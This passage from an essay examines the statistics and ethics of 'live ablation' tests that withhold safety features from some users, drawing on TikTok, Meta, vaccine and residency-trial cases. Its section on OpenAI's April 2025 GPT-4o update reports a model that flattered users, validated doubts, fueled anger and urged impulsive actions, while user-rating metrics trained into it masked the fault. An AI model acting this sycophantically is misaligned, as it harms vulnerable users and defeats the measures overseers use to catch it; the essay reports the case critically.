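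Other harms appear too late for a short test to measure. A feed that slowly makes someone's eating disorder worse may do most of its damage after a two-week test has ended. A company can run a longer test, but that exposes people for longer. It can also restore the component on schedule and keep tracking both groups, which catches some delayed effects without further exposure.

### The GPT-4o update

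In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI was comparing a new model with an old one, not running a live ablation, but the case shows how a live comparison can produce good results for a product that has become less safe.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. Offline tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but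 OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable test results instead.

The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the old version on Monday.

OpenAI writes that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals". The signals they did have were arguably misleading. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a model can earn better ratings by being more sycophantic, which is the fault the company needs to detect. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training for this update, so the tests judged the model partly by a measure it had been trained to improve.

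The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together may have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As with the two filters, testing each change alone could not show the effect of combining them.

OpenAI had also focused too much on short-term feedback and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, according to its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A user can give a thumbs-up to a reply that encourages a bad decision and regret the decision a month later.

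Press reports suggest that OpenAI had warnings from sources other than its metrics. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a republished New York Times investigation, says that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Slashdot's summary of it, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the spring model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. OpenAI writes that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and that some expert testers were concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

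OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over testers' concerns even when A/B results look good. A company running a live ablation could adopt a similar rule by having reviewers read a sample of conversations from both groups each day and authorizing them to switch the component back on, whatever the usage figures showed.

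## How many people, for how long, and when to stop

How many people a live ablation needs depends on how much protection the component gives, how rare the harm is and how sure the company wants to be. If the test is too small, people go without protection and the company still can't tell whether the component works, but a test that is too large or runs too long keeps people exposed after the company could have found out.

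### How many people come to harm

Suppose a company compares two groups of equal size and counts the people in each who come to serious harm. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

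Here p₀ is the share of people harmed with the component on, and p₁ the share harmed with it off. The two z values depend on how sure the company wants to be. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the size they expect. The z values are then 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

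When a harm is rare, 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₀ are both almost exactly 1, so the formula shortens to

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₀) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Multiplying n by the extra risk, p₁ − p₀, gives the excess harms the company should expect in the off group. If r is the ratio p₁ ÷ p₀, so that r = 2 means harm is twice as common without the component, then

expected excess harms = 7.85 × (r + 1) ÷ (r − 1)

This is derived from a textbook formula, not measured in a real test. The table applies it to a harm that affects 1 in 100,000 people while the component is on.

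| r | Users per group | Expected harms, on group | Expected harms, off group | Excess harms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 43 million | 432 | 518 | 86 |
| 1.5 | 7.9 million | 79 | 118 | 39 |
| 2 | 2.4 million | 24 | 47 | 24 |
| 10 | 107,000 | 1 | 11 | 10 |

The last formula doesn't contain p₀, so the expected number of excess harms doesn't depend on how rare the harm is. If the harm affected 1 in a million people instead of 1 in 100,000, a test for r = 2 would need about 24 million users per group instead of 2.4 million, but the expected excess would still be 24. This is because the test compares two counts of harmful events, and people who come to no harm add almost nothing to that comparison.

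Vaccine researchers also plan trials around the number of cases they need. *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD* describes a trial that needed 150 cases of Covid-19, which the researchers expected to require 32,000 to 40,000 participants. They planned to analyse the data early, once there were 75 cases, but infections rose so fast that the count passed 150 before they could.

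The table also shows that a weak safeguard needs a larger test than a strong one. This is dangerous because the company doesn't know r beforehand. Suppose it plans cautiously for r = 1.2 and puts 43 million people in each group, but harm is really ten times as common without the component. If nobody stops the test, the off group will suffer about 3,900 excess harms, when a test that caused about 10 would have been enough.

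The usual 80% power is also an odd choice for testing a safety component. Naqvi and colleagues explain that it comes from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false finding as about four times as serious as a missed one. A company that misses a real effect may remove a safeguard that protects people, which is probably worse than keeping a useless one. Naqvi and colleagues suggest 90% or 95% power when missing an effect would have severe consequences. Raising power from 80% to 90% increases the expected excess for r = 2 from 24 to about 32.

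### What the formula leaves out

The formula relies on an approximation that can fail when counts are small, so a company expecting only a few dozen events should check its plan with an exact test or a simulation. The approximation is sometimes accurate even at small counts. With 11 expected harms in one group and 1 in the other, an exact test has about a 79% chance of detecting the difference, close to the intended 80%.

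The groups don't have to be equal either. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention to reduce potentially inappropriate prescribing*, a study of older hospital patients, uses a version of the formula that allows for unequal groups. With nine on-group users for every off-group user, the expected excess becomes

7.85 × (r + 1/9) ÷ (r − 1)

For r = 2 that is about 17 instead of 24. (The approximation is too high here, and an exact test needs only about 14.) This reduction has no downside for users, since the extra people in the on group have the component anyway. However, even an unlimited on group would only lower the formula's result to about 16.

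Assigning whole communities pushes the number up again. Naqvi and colleagues correct for the similarity between neighbors by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of people in each community and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike their outcomes are. With communities of 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.001, the sample doubles. So does the number of excess harms, because the extra people in the off group face the same risk as the others.

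### What TikTok's test could detect

TikTok wanted to detect a change in how many people opened the app, which is far easier to measure than a rare harm. The smallest change in the share of active users that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n_off + 1/n_on)]

where p is the share of users active on a given day and 2.8 is the sum of the two z values. TikTok's real share isn't public, so the table assumes 60%. It compares the test with the design that the company's own reviewers later recommended and with a smaller one.

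| Design | Smallest detectable change | User-days without the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 million of 150 million users, for up to a year | 0.04 points | up to 5.5 billion |
| 1.8 million of 180 million users, for seven days | 0.10 points | 12.6 million |
| 150,000 of 150 million users, for seven days | 0.35 points | about 1 million |

The first design could detect a loss of about 56,000 daily users out of 90 million, which is extremely precise for a decision about a safeguard. The reviewers' design cuts exposure more than 400-fold, but the smallest change it can detect is less than three times as large, because precision depends on the square root of the number of people.

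The figures in the middle column are for a single day's comparison, so they don't cover a gradual loss of users. But TikTok could have used the smaller group for the full year. That would have exposed people for about 660 million user-days, 88% fewer than the actual design, and detected a slow change of 0.10 points.

It could have used an even smaller group by comparing each user's activity during the test with their activity before it. Naqvi and colleagues show that measuring each person's change removes much of the noise. If the correlation between the two periods is 0.7, the test needs 40% fewer people for the same precision. This works well for daily activity but not for rare harms, because almost nobody will have suffered them beforehand.

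The shorter design would still be a poor test of safety. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that serious harm affects 1 in 100,000 users a year with the safeguard on. Among 1.8 million people followed for a week, the expected number of such harms would be about a third of one. The year-long test could have detected a rise of about 27%, but by then about 40 more people would have come to harm. The reviewers' limits protect users well in a test of engagement, but a company can't expect a test of serious harm to give an answer under them.

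### Measuring something earlier than the harm

The most effective way to make a safety test smaller and shorter is to count something that happens sooner and more often. For example, a company could count the users who get at least ten videos about self-harm in a row on a given day. If it expects this to happen to 1% of users with the safeguard on and 2% with it off, each group needs about 2,300 people, a thousand times fewer than in the test for r = 2 above.

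The test still needs about 23 extra events, but each is now one bad run of videos. On average, 2,300 people in the off group would suffer only about 0.02 extra serious harms, if those harms occur at the rates used earlier.

The drawback, as with Nextdoor's counts of offensive posts, is having to assume a link between exposure and harm. An early measure can also change for temporary reasons. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* describes a test in which Microsoft News replaced a link to Outlook with one to the Mail app, and clicks rose by 28%. The increase shrank day after day, because confused users had been clicking repeatedly. A crisis banner could produce a similar burst of clicks in its first week. Microsoft recommends breaking every result down by date, which would reveal such a burst.

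An earlier measure can therefore show that a limit on repetitive videos isn't reducing them, which is reason enough to fix the limit. If the limit does reduce them, someone still has to show that people are better off, and that may take evidence from outside the company.

### When nobody is harmed

A company may finish a small test, find no serious harm in the off group, and conclude that it can do without the component. That conclusion is nearly always too strong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatments, gives a simple way to see why. If no harm occurs among *n* people, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harm is about

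3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from finding the rate of harm at which a group of *n* people would have only a 5% chance of all being unharmed. For example, if none of the 1,250 patients in *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, had developed liver problems, the true rate could still have been as high as 2.4 per 1,000. The researchers expected about 16 such problems even if the drug caused none, so they also planned a comparison group.

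The largest placebo group that New York alleges had about 28,000 users. For a group that size, the rule gives a limit of roughly 1 in 9,300, so TikTok couldn't have ruled out serious harm at that rate even if it had looked for it and found none.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, but the limit for a small subgroup can be alarmingly high. If a week-long test on 100,000 ChatGPT users found no harm, the limit for the whole group would be 3 in 100,000. By OpenAI's estimate, about 150 of those users would show signs of possible suicidal planning that week, and the limit for them would be 3 in 150, or 2%.

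All of these limits assume that the company would have heard about every case. If it hears about only one in five, the limit is five times as high. The guide advises asking how thorough the search was, how many people it covered and for how long. We learn almost nothing from a test with no reported cases among 10,000 people if nobody followed them up.

### Looking at the results early

A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a test ends early. Applying one requires checking the results during the test, and repeated checks make a false finding more likely. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large when the component has no effect, is below 5%. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of getting at least one significant result by luck is about 14%. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*,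 found that continuous checking can more than double the rate of false findings even in an online test with 10,000 observations, a common size.

Statisticians deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. For one look halfway and one at the end, two common rules set these thresholds:

- Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 2.9% at both looks.
- The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires one below about 0.5% halfway and 4.8% at the end.

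Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early, but a test that runs to the end then needs more people. With five looks, it raises the maximum size by about 23%, so the expected excess for r = 2 can reach 29 instead of 24. O'Brien–Fleming adds only about 3%, but it rarely stops a test early. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* uses Pocock's rule in its simulations and notes that some vaccine companies preferred variants of O'Brien–Fleming, which may lead to longer studies.

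Johari and Pekelis propose "always valid" p-values, which let people check a dashboard whenever they like and stop at any moment without inflating the rate of false findings. However, a result needs more data to become significant than it would with a single planned look.

It also makes sense to schedule looks by the number of harms, because the strength of the evidence depends mainly on that number. *Master statistical analysis plan*, which covers trials of a mosquito bait in Kenya, Mali and Zambia, scheduled looks in the Kenyan trial after 415 and 622 malaria-related events, or after half and three-quarters of the planned follow-up time if that came first. The time limit is sensible because a test in which reports arrive slowly might otherwise go unexamined for months.

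### A lower bar for stopping

In a live ablation, more harm in the group with the component switched off is both a reason to stop and evidence that the component works. In a drug trial, by contrast, evidence that patients are worse off counts against the drug. A company that stops a live ablation as soon as it has reason for concern will therefore often restore the component without having proved its value.

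Suppose two equal groups have suffered ten serious harms between them, eight of them in the off group. If the component had no effect, a split at least that lopsided towards the off group would occur 5.5% of the time. Claiming that the component works normally requires a probability of 2.5% or less in one direction. If nine of the ten harms were in the off group, the probability would be 1.1%. A company could set a threshold of 10% for stopping the test and still require 2.5% for the claim. It would then stop at eight to two, without learning whether more data would have supported the claim.

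The lower bar for stopping will cause false alarms, but these do less damage in a live ablation than in other experiments. *Should I Stop or Should I Go* (2023), a paper on early stopping, warns that ending an experiment wrongly can deprive society of a useful innovation. In a live ablation, a false alarm gives the off group back a safeguard that most people already have. The company loses evidence, and it will have exposed the off group to risk for little in return. It also shouldn't simply restart the test after each alarm, because the harms from each attempt add up.

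A company needs separate evidence thresholds for releasing a feature and for restoring a crisis safeguard. Microsoft's tests typically last seven days, and it requires stronger statistical evidence to draw a conclusion before the planned end, so that early results are more trustworthy. That is a good rule for release decisions, but using it to decide when to restore a crisis safeguard would leave people unprotected while the evidence accumulated.

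### The rotavirus vaccine trial

A vaccine trial from the early 2000s is a good model for monitoring a rare harm. In 1999, a manufacturer withdrew a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants, after the vaccine appeared to cause intussusception, a bowel blockage, in about 1 in 10,000 recipients. Earlier trials had detected no link. New vaccines at the time usually had safety data from 5,000 to 10,000 people, too few to rule out a risk that small. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008) explain in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* how Merck designed a trial of a successor vaccine specifically to check for this danger. About 70,000 infants took part, and half of them received a placebo.

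The trial's stopping rule made it easier than usual to stop for harm. After each confirmed case, an independent board compared the number of cases in the two groups, and could recommend stopping if the vaccine group had significantly more. The designers deliberately did not correct for the repeated comparisons. With no cases in the placebo group, six cases in the vaccine group during the main 42-day window after a dose would have met the threshold, but five would not.

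Because several rules operated at once on small counts, the designers tested the plan by simulating 10,000 trials for each level of risk:

- With a harmless vaccine, the trial would have stopped early by mistake 6% of the time.
- With a vaccine that raised the risk at least sixfold, it would almost certainly have stopped early.
- With the risks recorded for the withdrawn vaccine, it would have crossed a safety line 85% or 91% of the time, depending on which earlier study supplied the figures.

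A mistaken stop in 6 trials out of 100 is worth accepting for that much protection, though the rule is less sensitive to smaller risks. To declare the vaccine safe at the end, researchers had to rule out only a more than tenfold increase in risk, because they expected about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants. A company that removes a safeguard for 70,000 users may also be able to rule out only large increases in risk.

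The trial's staff contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and asked study sites to report any suspected case within 24 hours. A committee that didn't know which infants had received the vaccine decided whether each case was genuine. More than 99.9% of participants completed the safety follow-up. Few companies know nearly as much about what happens to their users, so most would have far less data for applying the same stopping rule.

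### Who watches the test

The team that designed a live ablation usually wants it to finish, so someone else should watch the counts. In the vaccine trial, the board was separate from Merck and saw which group each confirmed case belonged to. It also reviewed all other safety data every six months, in case the vaccine was causing harm nobody had predicted. It combined the statistical limits with clinical judgment. A company could set up a similar board with at least one outside clinician, and let it restore the component without asking the product team.

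The board should monitor high-risk users separately, because an average over all users can hide harm to them. If detection keeps running in the group with the safety component switched off, the board can apply a stopping rule to flagged users alone.

The company should also stop a test that can no longer produce an answer. Microsoft tells its teams to check early whether the two groups have the expected sizes, because a mismatch usually makes every result untrustworthy. Continuing after a mismatch wastes time in most product tests, but in a live ablation it would also leave people without protection while the company collects data it will have to throw away.

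### Turning the component back on automatically

Software can stop a test without waiting for a board to meet. O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Best Practices* describes an "automated kill", which returns an experiment to "the control or safe state" when a measure crosses a limit. Microsoft has automatically shut down a test of its search engine Bing when a bug sent people to an error page.

In a live ablation, the control may not be the safe state. In TikTok's backtest, the control was the old feed, so an ordinary automated kill switch that restored the control would have removed the safeguard from the other 90% of users. The company has to define the safe state as the component being on for everyone. It should also restore the component if the monitoring breaks, because a lack of alarms isn't evidence of safety when the system that raises them is down.

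Every test should have an expiry date written into the software, so that the component switches back on unless someone renews the test. This protects users if the project loses its owner or the team forgets about the test. A company can also limit how long each person goes without the component. If it needs an off group for twelve weeks, it could replace the members every week, so that nobody is in the group for more than seven days. But total exposure stays the same, and the company can no longer measure slow effects.

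The most detailed public account of automatic stopping comes from a different kind of experiment at Meta. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests changes to Meta's recommendation software before release. The system sends recorded requests to the old and new versions, and users never see the replies. But the tested software can still call on services that users are relying on, so a faulty test can crash those services.

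To reduce this danger, FIRE sends the calls to separate copies of a service where it can, limits other calls to a small set of machines, and runs monitors that cancel a test after several bad readings in a row. Over 90 days, the copies had more than 200,000 crashes and other abnormal exits, many of them repeats of the same fault, without directly affecting the machines that served users. In a separate three-month period, the monitors cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service.

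The median time from the first bad reading to cancellation was 62 seconds for monitors that watched the general health of a service (534 cases) and 121 seconds for monitors that traced errors to a particular experiment (14 cases). The first bad reading could come some time after the problem began, and these times don't include that delay.

These results show that automatic cancellation can work on a very large system, but they don't cover harm to users. FIRE's monitors check for crashes, errors and invalid results, which show up in server records within seconds. Nadgowda and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't prevent a failure that happens instantly. Also, about 81% of the monitors' cancellations came from a detector that doesn't prove the experiment caused the trouble. That lack of proof is tolerable in a live ablation, because the right response to harm is to restore the component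 even if the cause is unknown.

The harm from a missing safeguard may take weeks to develop, so its monitors should run until the test is over and for some time afterwards. FIRE instead switches each monitor off after a set period, so that long experiments avoid unnecessary checks. That suits software faults, which tend to appear early.

### When the bad news arrives late

A fast shutdown is of little use if the company learns about harm slowly. Suppose a test causes 24 excess harms over 60 days, or 0.4 a day, and serious incidents take 30 days on average to reach the company. About 12 more excess harms will occur between the incident that triggers the stopping rule and the company learning of it. Cutting the reporting delay to five days would prevent about ten of them, while cutting the shutdown time from an hour to 62 seconds would prevent almost none.

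Slow outcomes cause the same trouble even when everyone reports promptly. *Interim analysis for binary outcome trials with a long fixed follow-up time* describes a trial that enrolls people steadily over four years and first analyzes the results when half of them have completed 12 months. By then, about three years in, three-quarters of the participants have joined. A company can avoid this by starting with a small off group and adding people only once its results look safe. The test then takes longer, but fewer people have been exposed by the time the first warning comes.

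TikTok reviewed Chase Nasca's account about 13 months after his death, too late to trigger a stopping rule in a test that ran for up to a year. If a company expects to learn about serious harm this late, it should base its stopping rule on something it can see the same day, such as a rise in flagged messages or in runs of distressing videos, and restore the component before it knows whether more serious harm has occurred.

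## Consent and the case for and against running the test

Limiting the size and duration of a live ablation reduces its harm, but some people still go without the safety component, usually without having been asked. Whether that is acceptable depends mostly on what these people would have had without the test, and on how sure the company is that the component protects them.

### The case for testing

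A company that changes a product for everyone at once is also running an experiment, but without a control group, and it may never learn the result. The bioethicist Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, argues that people overlook this and so judge tests too harshly, a habit she calls the "A/B illusion". Collins, in *Please experiment on us*, quotes an example from an article Meyer wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris: when the dating site OkCupid started, it advised people whom to date without knowing whether its algorithm worked.

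Suppose a company could reasonably give everyone version A or version B, and it doesn't know which is better. It gives A to a random half of its users and B to the rest. Every user gets a version that the company could reasonably have given them anyway. The users haven't consented to the test, but the company wouldn't have asked for their consent to a general release of A or B either. The test only adds a way for the company to find out which version is better, so that it can then give that version to everyone.

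*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) describes a case at Pearson, an education company that randomly assigned schools to three versions of its teaching software. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and one showed none. Critics attacked the test, although nobody seems to have minded when every student had software without messages. The students without messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have followed its instincts and given everyone a worse version.

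The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, according to an analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney. If Meta had kept the program for a random tenth of US users for a few months, it could have measured what the rest lost. This would have left fewer people without fact-checking than Meta's decision did, though some people would have called it an experiment on the public.

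In a talk about the 2019 paper, Meyer went further and said that organizations able to randomize often have an ethical obligation to experiment. This argument is persuasive when a safeguard might be doing harm. If a company suspects that its crisis banner drives people away but never checks, it is taking a risk with all its users.

### Whether people object to experiments as such

Meyer and her colleagues looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Some read that he prints the precautions on every doctor's badge, others that he hangs posters in every treatment room, and others that he runs an experiment that randomly assigns each patient to one of the two methods. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges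 scored 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35, and the experiment 2.74.

The same pattern appeared in most of the other scenarios, and among healthcare workers as well as the public. It was weaker, but still present, when patients at a walk-in clinic already got one of two blood-pressure drugs depending on which doctor was free. None of the scenarios mentioned consent, yet 18% of the people who commented on an experiment complained that consent was missing or that nobody had been notified, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone.

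Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, offered a simpler explanation. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each unacceptable to 30%, but a lottery between them is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody dislikes lotteries. The researchers therefore estimated how people would have rated whichever policy they liked less, and compared that with the ratings of the experiment. Across seven scenarios, the less-liked policy averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, which left no sign of aversion to the experiment itself.

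Their estimate had to pair answers from different people, because each participant in the original studies had rated only one option. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, solved this by asking 1,955 people to rate all three options. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below even the policy they liked less. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment while objecting to neither policy. But while 44% ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37% ranked it best.

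Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports seven further studies. Experiment aversion appeared only in the one that copied an original study exactly. The other six varied the wording, the countries and the answer options. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) argues in reply that so many changes at once make it impossible to tell which one removed the effect. *Aversion to pragmatic randomized controlled trials* (Vogt, Heck and colleagues, 2024) reports surveys of more than 5,000 clinicians and laypeople from 2020 and 2021. Depending on the scenario and the group, 28% to 57% rated an experiment below both treatments it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both.

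People may also behave differently from how they answer surveys. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about a program that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. Support for an experiment grew as the question moved from morality to a real decision:

| Question | Share choosing the experiment |
| --- | --- |
| Which option is morally most appropriate? | 39% |
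| Which option would you choose? (hypothetical) | 61% |
| Which option do you choose for 200 real households? | 72% |
| The same real choice, put to 75 policy experts and practitioners | 67% |

However, the households had little at stake, and participants in the last two rows could earn money by later predicting which policy worked better, so they had a reason to want the information.

Some people do seem to dislike experiments in themselves, and how many depends heavily on how the question is worded. But this can't explain away the anger at TikTok, because the surveys compared policies that most people found acceptable. To test whether a critic of the backtest is under an illusion, it is better to ask whether TikTok could acceptably have left all its users on the old feed once the safer one was ready. Anyone who says no is consistent in objecting when TikTok left 10% of them on it. OkCupid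 caused outrage by lying to customers about how well they matched, and Dietvorst and colleagues make the similar point that the lie would have been objectionable without any experiment.

Meyer and colleagues also warn that decision-makers who expect objections may run their tests in secret. Secrecy is a poor response because it keeps people from objecting to the tests that deserve it.

### When the company already believes the component works

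The A/B argument depends on equipoise, which is real uncertainty among informed people about which arm of an experiment is better for participants. Meyer and colleagues accept this, and write that many ethicists would consider a trial unethical if it gave some people a treatment already known to be worse than the care available outside the trial.

Equipoise is uncertainty among experts as a group, so individual experts can still have a preference. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* surveyed 75 clinicians in Pakistan about a trial of talking therapy for young people who self-harm. It asked which treatment each clinician preferred, to find out whether they were uncertain as a group. A product manager's hunch that a safeguard works is therefore not enough to rule out a test. One skeptical engineer also can't create equipoise if nearly everyone else who knows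 the evidence expects people to be worse off without the safeguard.

A small calculation shows how quickly the argument weakens. Suppose a safeguard either prevents 20 harms in a group of a given size or causes 20, and let *p* be the probability that it prevents them. The expected number of excess harms from switching it off is

20 × *p* − 20 × (1 − *p*) = 20 × (2*p* − 1)

At *p* = 50%, the expected number of harms is the same in both groups, so a participant has no reason to prefer either. At *p* = 80%, the off group can expect 12 extra harms. If the safeguard could only help or do nothing, the off group could expect 20 × *p* extra harms, which is above zero if the safeguard has any chance of working.

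Equipoise requires both uncertainty about whether a safeguard works and a plausible way in which people could be better off without it. A crisis banner can meet the second condition, because some people who see it may feel brushed off and stop talking. A plausible benefit is harder to find for removing a limit on runs of distressing videos, but some lonely people may find comfort in videos by others who feel the same. Nothing public suggests that TikTok ran its backtest out of concern for these people. It had said publicly that too much of such material could have a negative effect, and it gave the new feed to nine users in ten.

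That wide release also weakens the A/B argument. Without the backtest, the people in the off group would presumably have received the safeguard too, so the test made them worse off. Facebook's plan for countries at risk of violence would not have made its control group worse off. TikTok could answer that it would never have released the safeguard so widely without a way to measure the cost, in which case the test benefited the other 90%. That may be true, but TikTok would be relying on a condition it had set itself.

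### Two trials of doctors' working hours

The closest medical parallel is a pair of trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, that relaxed limits on the working hours of American medical residents. Since 2011, the body that accredits training programs had capped first-year residents' shifts at 16 hours, partly to protect patients from mistakes by exhausted doctors. But shorter shifts mean more handovers between doctors, and important information can get lost in them. The cap could therefore plausibly harm patients, and nobody had settled whether this danger was greater than that of exhaustion.

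The accrediting body waived some of its rules so that researchers could test the effect of relaxing them. In FIRST, they randomly assigned 117 surgical training programs to standard or flexible limits on residents' hours for the 2014–15 academic year. Flexible programs didn't have to observe the maximum shift lengths or the minimum rest between shifts, but residents still couldn't average more than 80 hours a week. iCOMPARE ran a similar comparison in 63 internal-medicine programs the following year.

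Among about 139,000 surgical patients in FIRST, 9.1% of those in flexible programs died or had a serious complication within 30 days, compared with 9.0% in standard programs. In iCOMPARE, 30-day mortality fell from 12.6% to 12.5% in flexible programs and from 12.7% to 12.2% in standard ones. iCOMPARE was designed to accept flexible hours if it could rule out a disadvantage of 1 percentage point. It ruled out anything above 0.93, which met that standard but left room for as many as nine extra deaths per 1,000 patients. First-year residents with flexible hours in iCOMPARE were less satisfied with their education and well-being than those in standard programs.

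In November 2015, the consumer group Public Citizen and the American Medical Student Association complained to federal regulators about two trials in which some medical residents worked very long shifts. Neither the residents nor the patients had given individual consent, and the groups argued that the shifts put residents at risk of car crashes, needle injuries and depression. A resident who disliked the assigned schedule could hardly quit without damaging their career. Vogt and colleagues list both trials among those that drew considerable criticism from physician-scientists, ethicists and regulators.

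Defenders replied with a version of Meyer's argument. Hospitals routinely set doctors' schedules without asking doctors or patients. The accrediting body had imposed the 16-hour cap on every program without a randomized trial, and first-year residents had worked longer shifts before 2011. A trial that assigned half the programs to each schedule was therefore, they argued, no worse than choosing one schedule for all of them.

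This is a good answer to the charge that the trials knowingly gave patients worse care. It is a weaker answer on the risks to the residents themselves, because the benefits of being better rested are fairly obvious and the programs could have told applicants about the trial before they joined. But FIRST and iCOMPARE measured deaths and complications, an outside body had approved the changes to its own rules, and the researchers published their findings. In TikTok's backtest, by contrast, the known outcomes measured how much people used the app, and the public learned about the test through litigation.

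### The Declaration of Helsinki

Medicine has a written rule for withholding a treatment that works. The current version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, dates from October 2024. It normally requires researchers to test a new intervention against the best proven one. If no proven intervention exists, they may use a placebo or no intervention. If one does exist, they may withhold it only if they have a compelling and scientifically sound reason and the participants who go without it face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result.

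The declaration covers medical research, and a company testing a video feed may never have considered itself bound by it. It is still a sensible standard for deciding which live ablations are acceptable. Switching off a proven filter for mildly rude comments could meet both conditions, but switching off a proven suicide safeguard to count serious incidents could not, because that test is designed to measure the extra risk of serious harm.

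Most companies have never shown that a given safeguard prevents injury, so they could say that no "proven" intervention exists and that the rule lets them withhold the safeguard. A company that avoids testing would then have more freedom than one that has done careful research. It would be safer to apply the second condition to any component that informed people expect to prevent serious harm, even if no one has proved that it does.

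### Withholding and removing

Withholding a new safeguard seems milder than removing an old one, because nobody loses anything they had. It is reasonable to treat the cases differently because people may have come to rely on the old safeguard, and because the company usually knows less about the new one, so equipoise (real uncertainty about which option is better) is more likely.

Neither reason always holds. Users can't rely on a safeguard they have never heard of, however old it is. Some old safeguards also have no better evidence behind them than the 16-hour cap did, and the weak evidence for that cap made a trial that removed it easier to defend than it first appears. For a person in danger, it makes no difference whether the company removed the help last week or never provided it.

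The difference also shrinks with time. In the first week after a release, a company can fairly say that it is introducing a safeguard gradually and watching for faults. A year later, if 90% of users have the safeguard and there are no new faults to look for, the company is choosing to leave the other 10% without it.

### Testing protection and testing its cost

Switching off a safeguard exposes users to the same danger whether the test measures how well the safeguard protects people or how much it reduces engagement. If a test of protection shows that the safeguard is useless or harmful, those users and others can benefit from a replacement. The company learns something about its revenue from an engagement test, for example when it finds that the safeguard reduces daily use by 0.04 percentage points.

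The company may not know how many users it will lose and still be confident that a safeguard is better for users, so uncertainty about engagement isn't equipoise. The problem resembles one of six that *Towards ethical good practice in cash transfer trials and their evaluation* lists for field experiments on poverty: researchers may treat people as a means to an end, particularly if nobody has asked for their consent.

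The best defense of engagement tests is that they can save a safeguard. Executives may block a limit because they fear it will drive users away, and evidence that the loss is tiny could change their minds. Nextdoor's finding that its filter had no detectable effect on visits is evidence of this kind. But this defense supports only a small test on adults, before the release, with a commitment to keep the safeguard if the loss is below a stated figure. Without that commitment, the same evidence could be used to justify dropping the safeguard.

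### Silence and false assurance

Telling unprotected people that they are protected is worse than only leaving them unprotected, because it also takes away their reason to protect themselves. People who receive a placebo in a drug trial have normally agreed to that possibility, but according to New York, the users in TikTok's placebo tests had not. A company can't defend such a test with the A/B argument, because giving everyone a fake safety control would never be acceptable.

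This distinction seems to me the most robust of the three because it doesn't depend on how likely harm is or how old the safeguard is. It also applies to tests without fake buttons. If a company advertises a safeguard to parents while 10% of accounts lack it, the company has misled those parents. It can easily avoid this by saying in the same announcement that some accounts won't have the feature yet.

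### Four ways to handle consent

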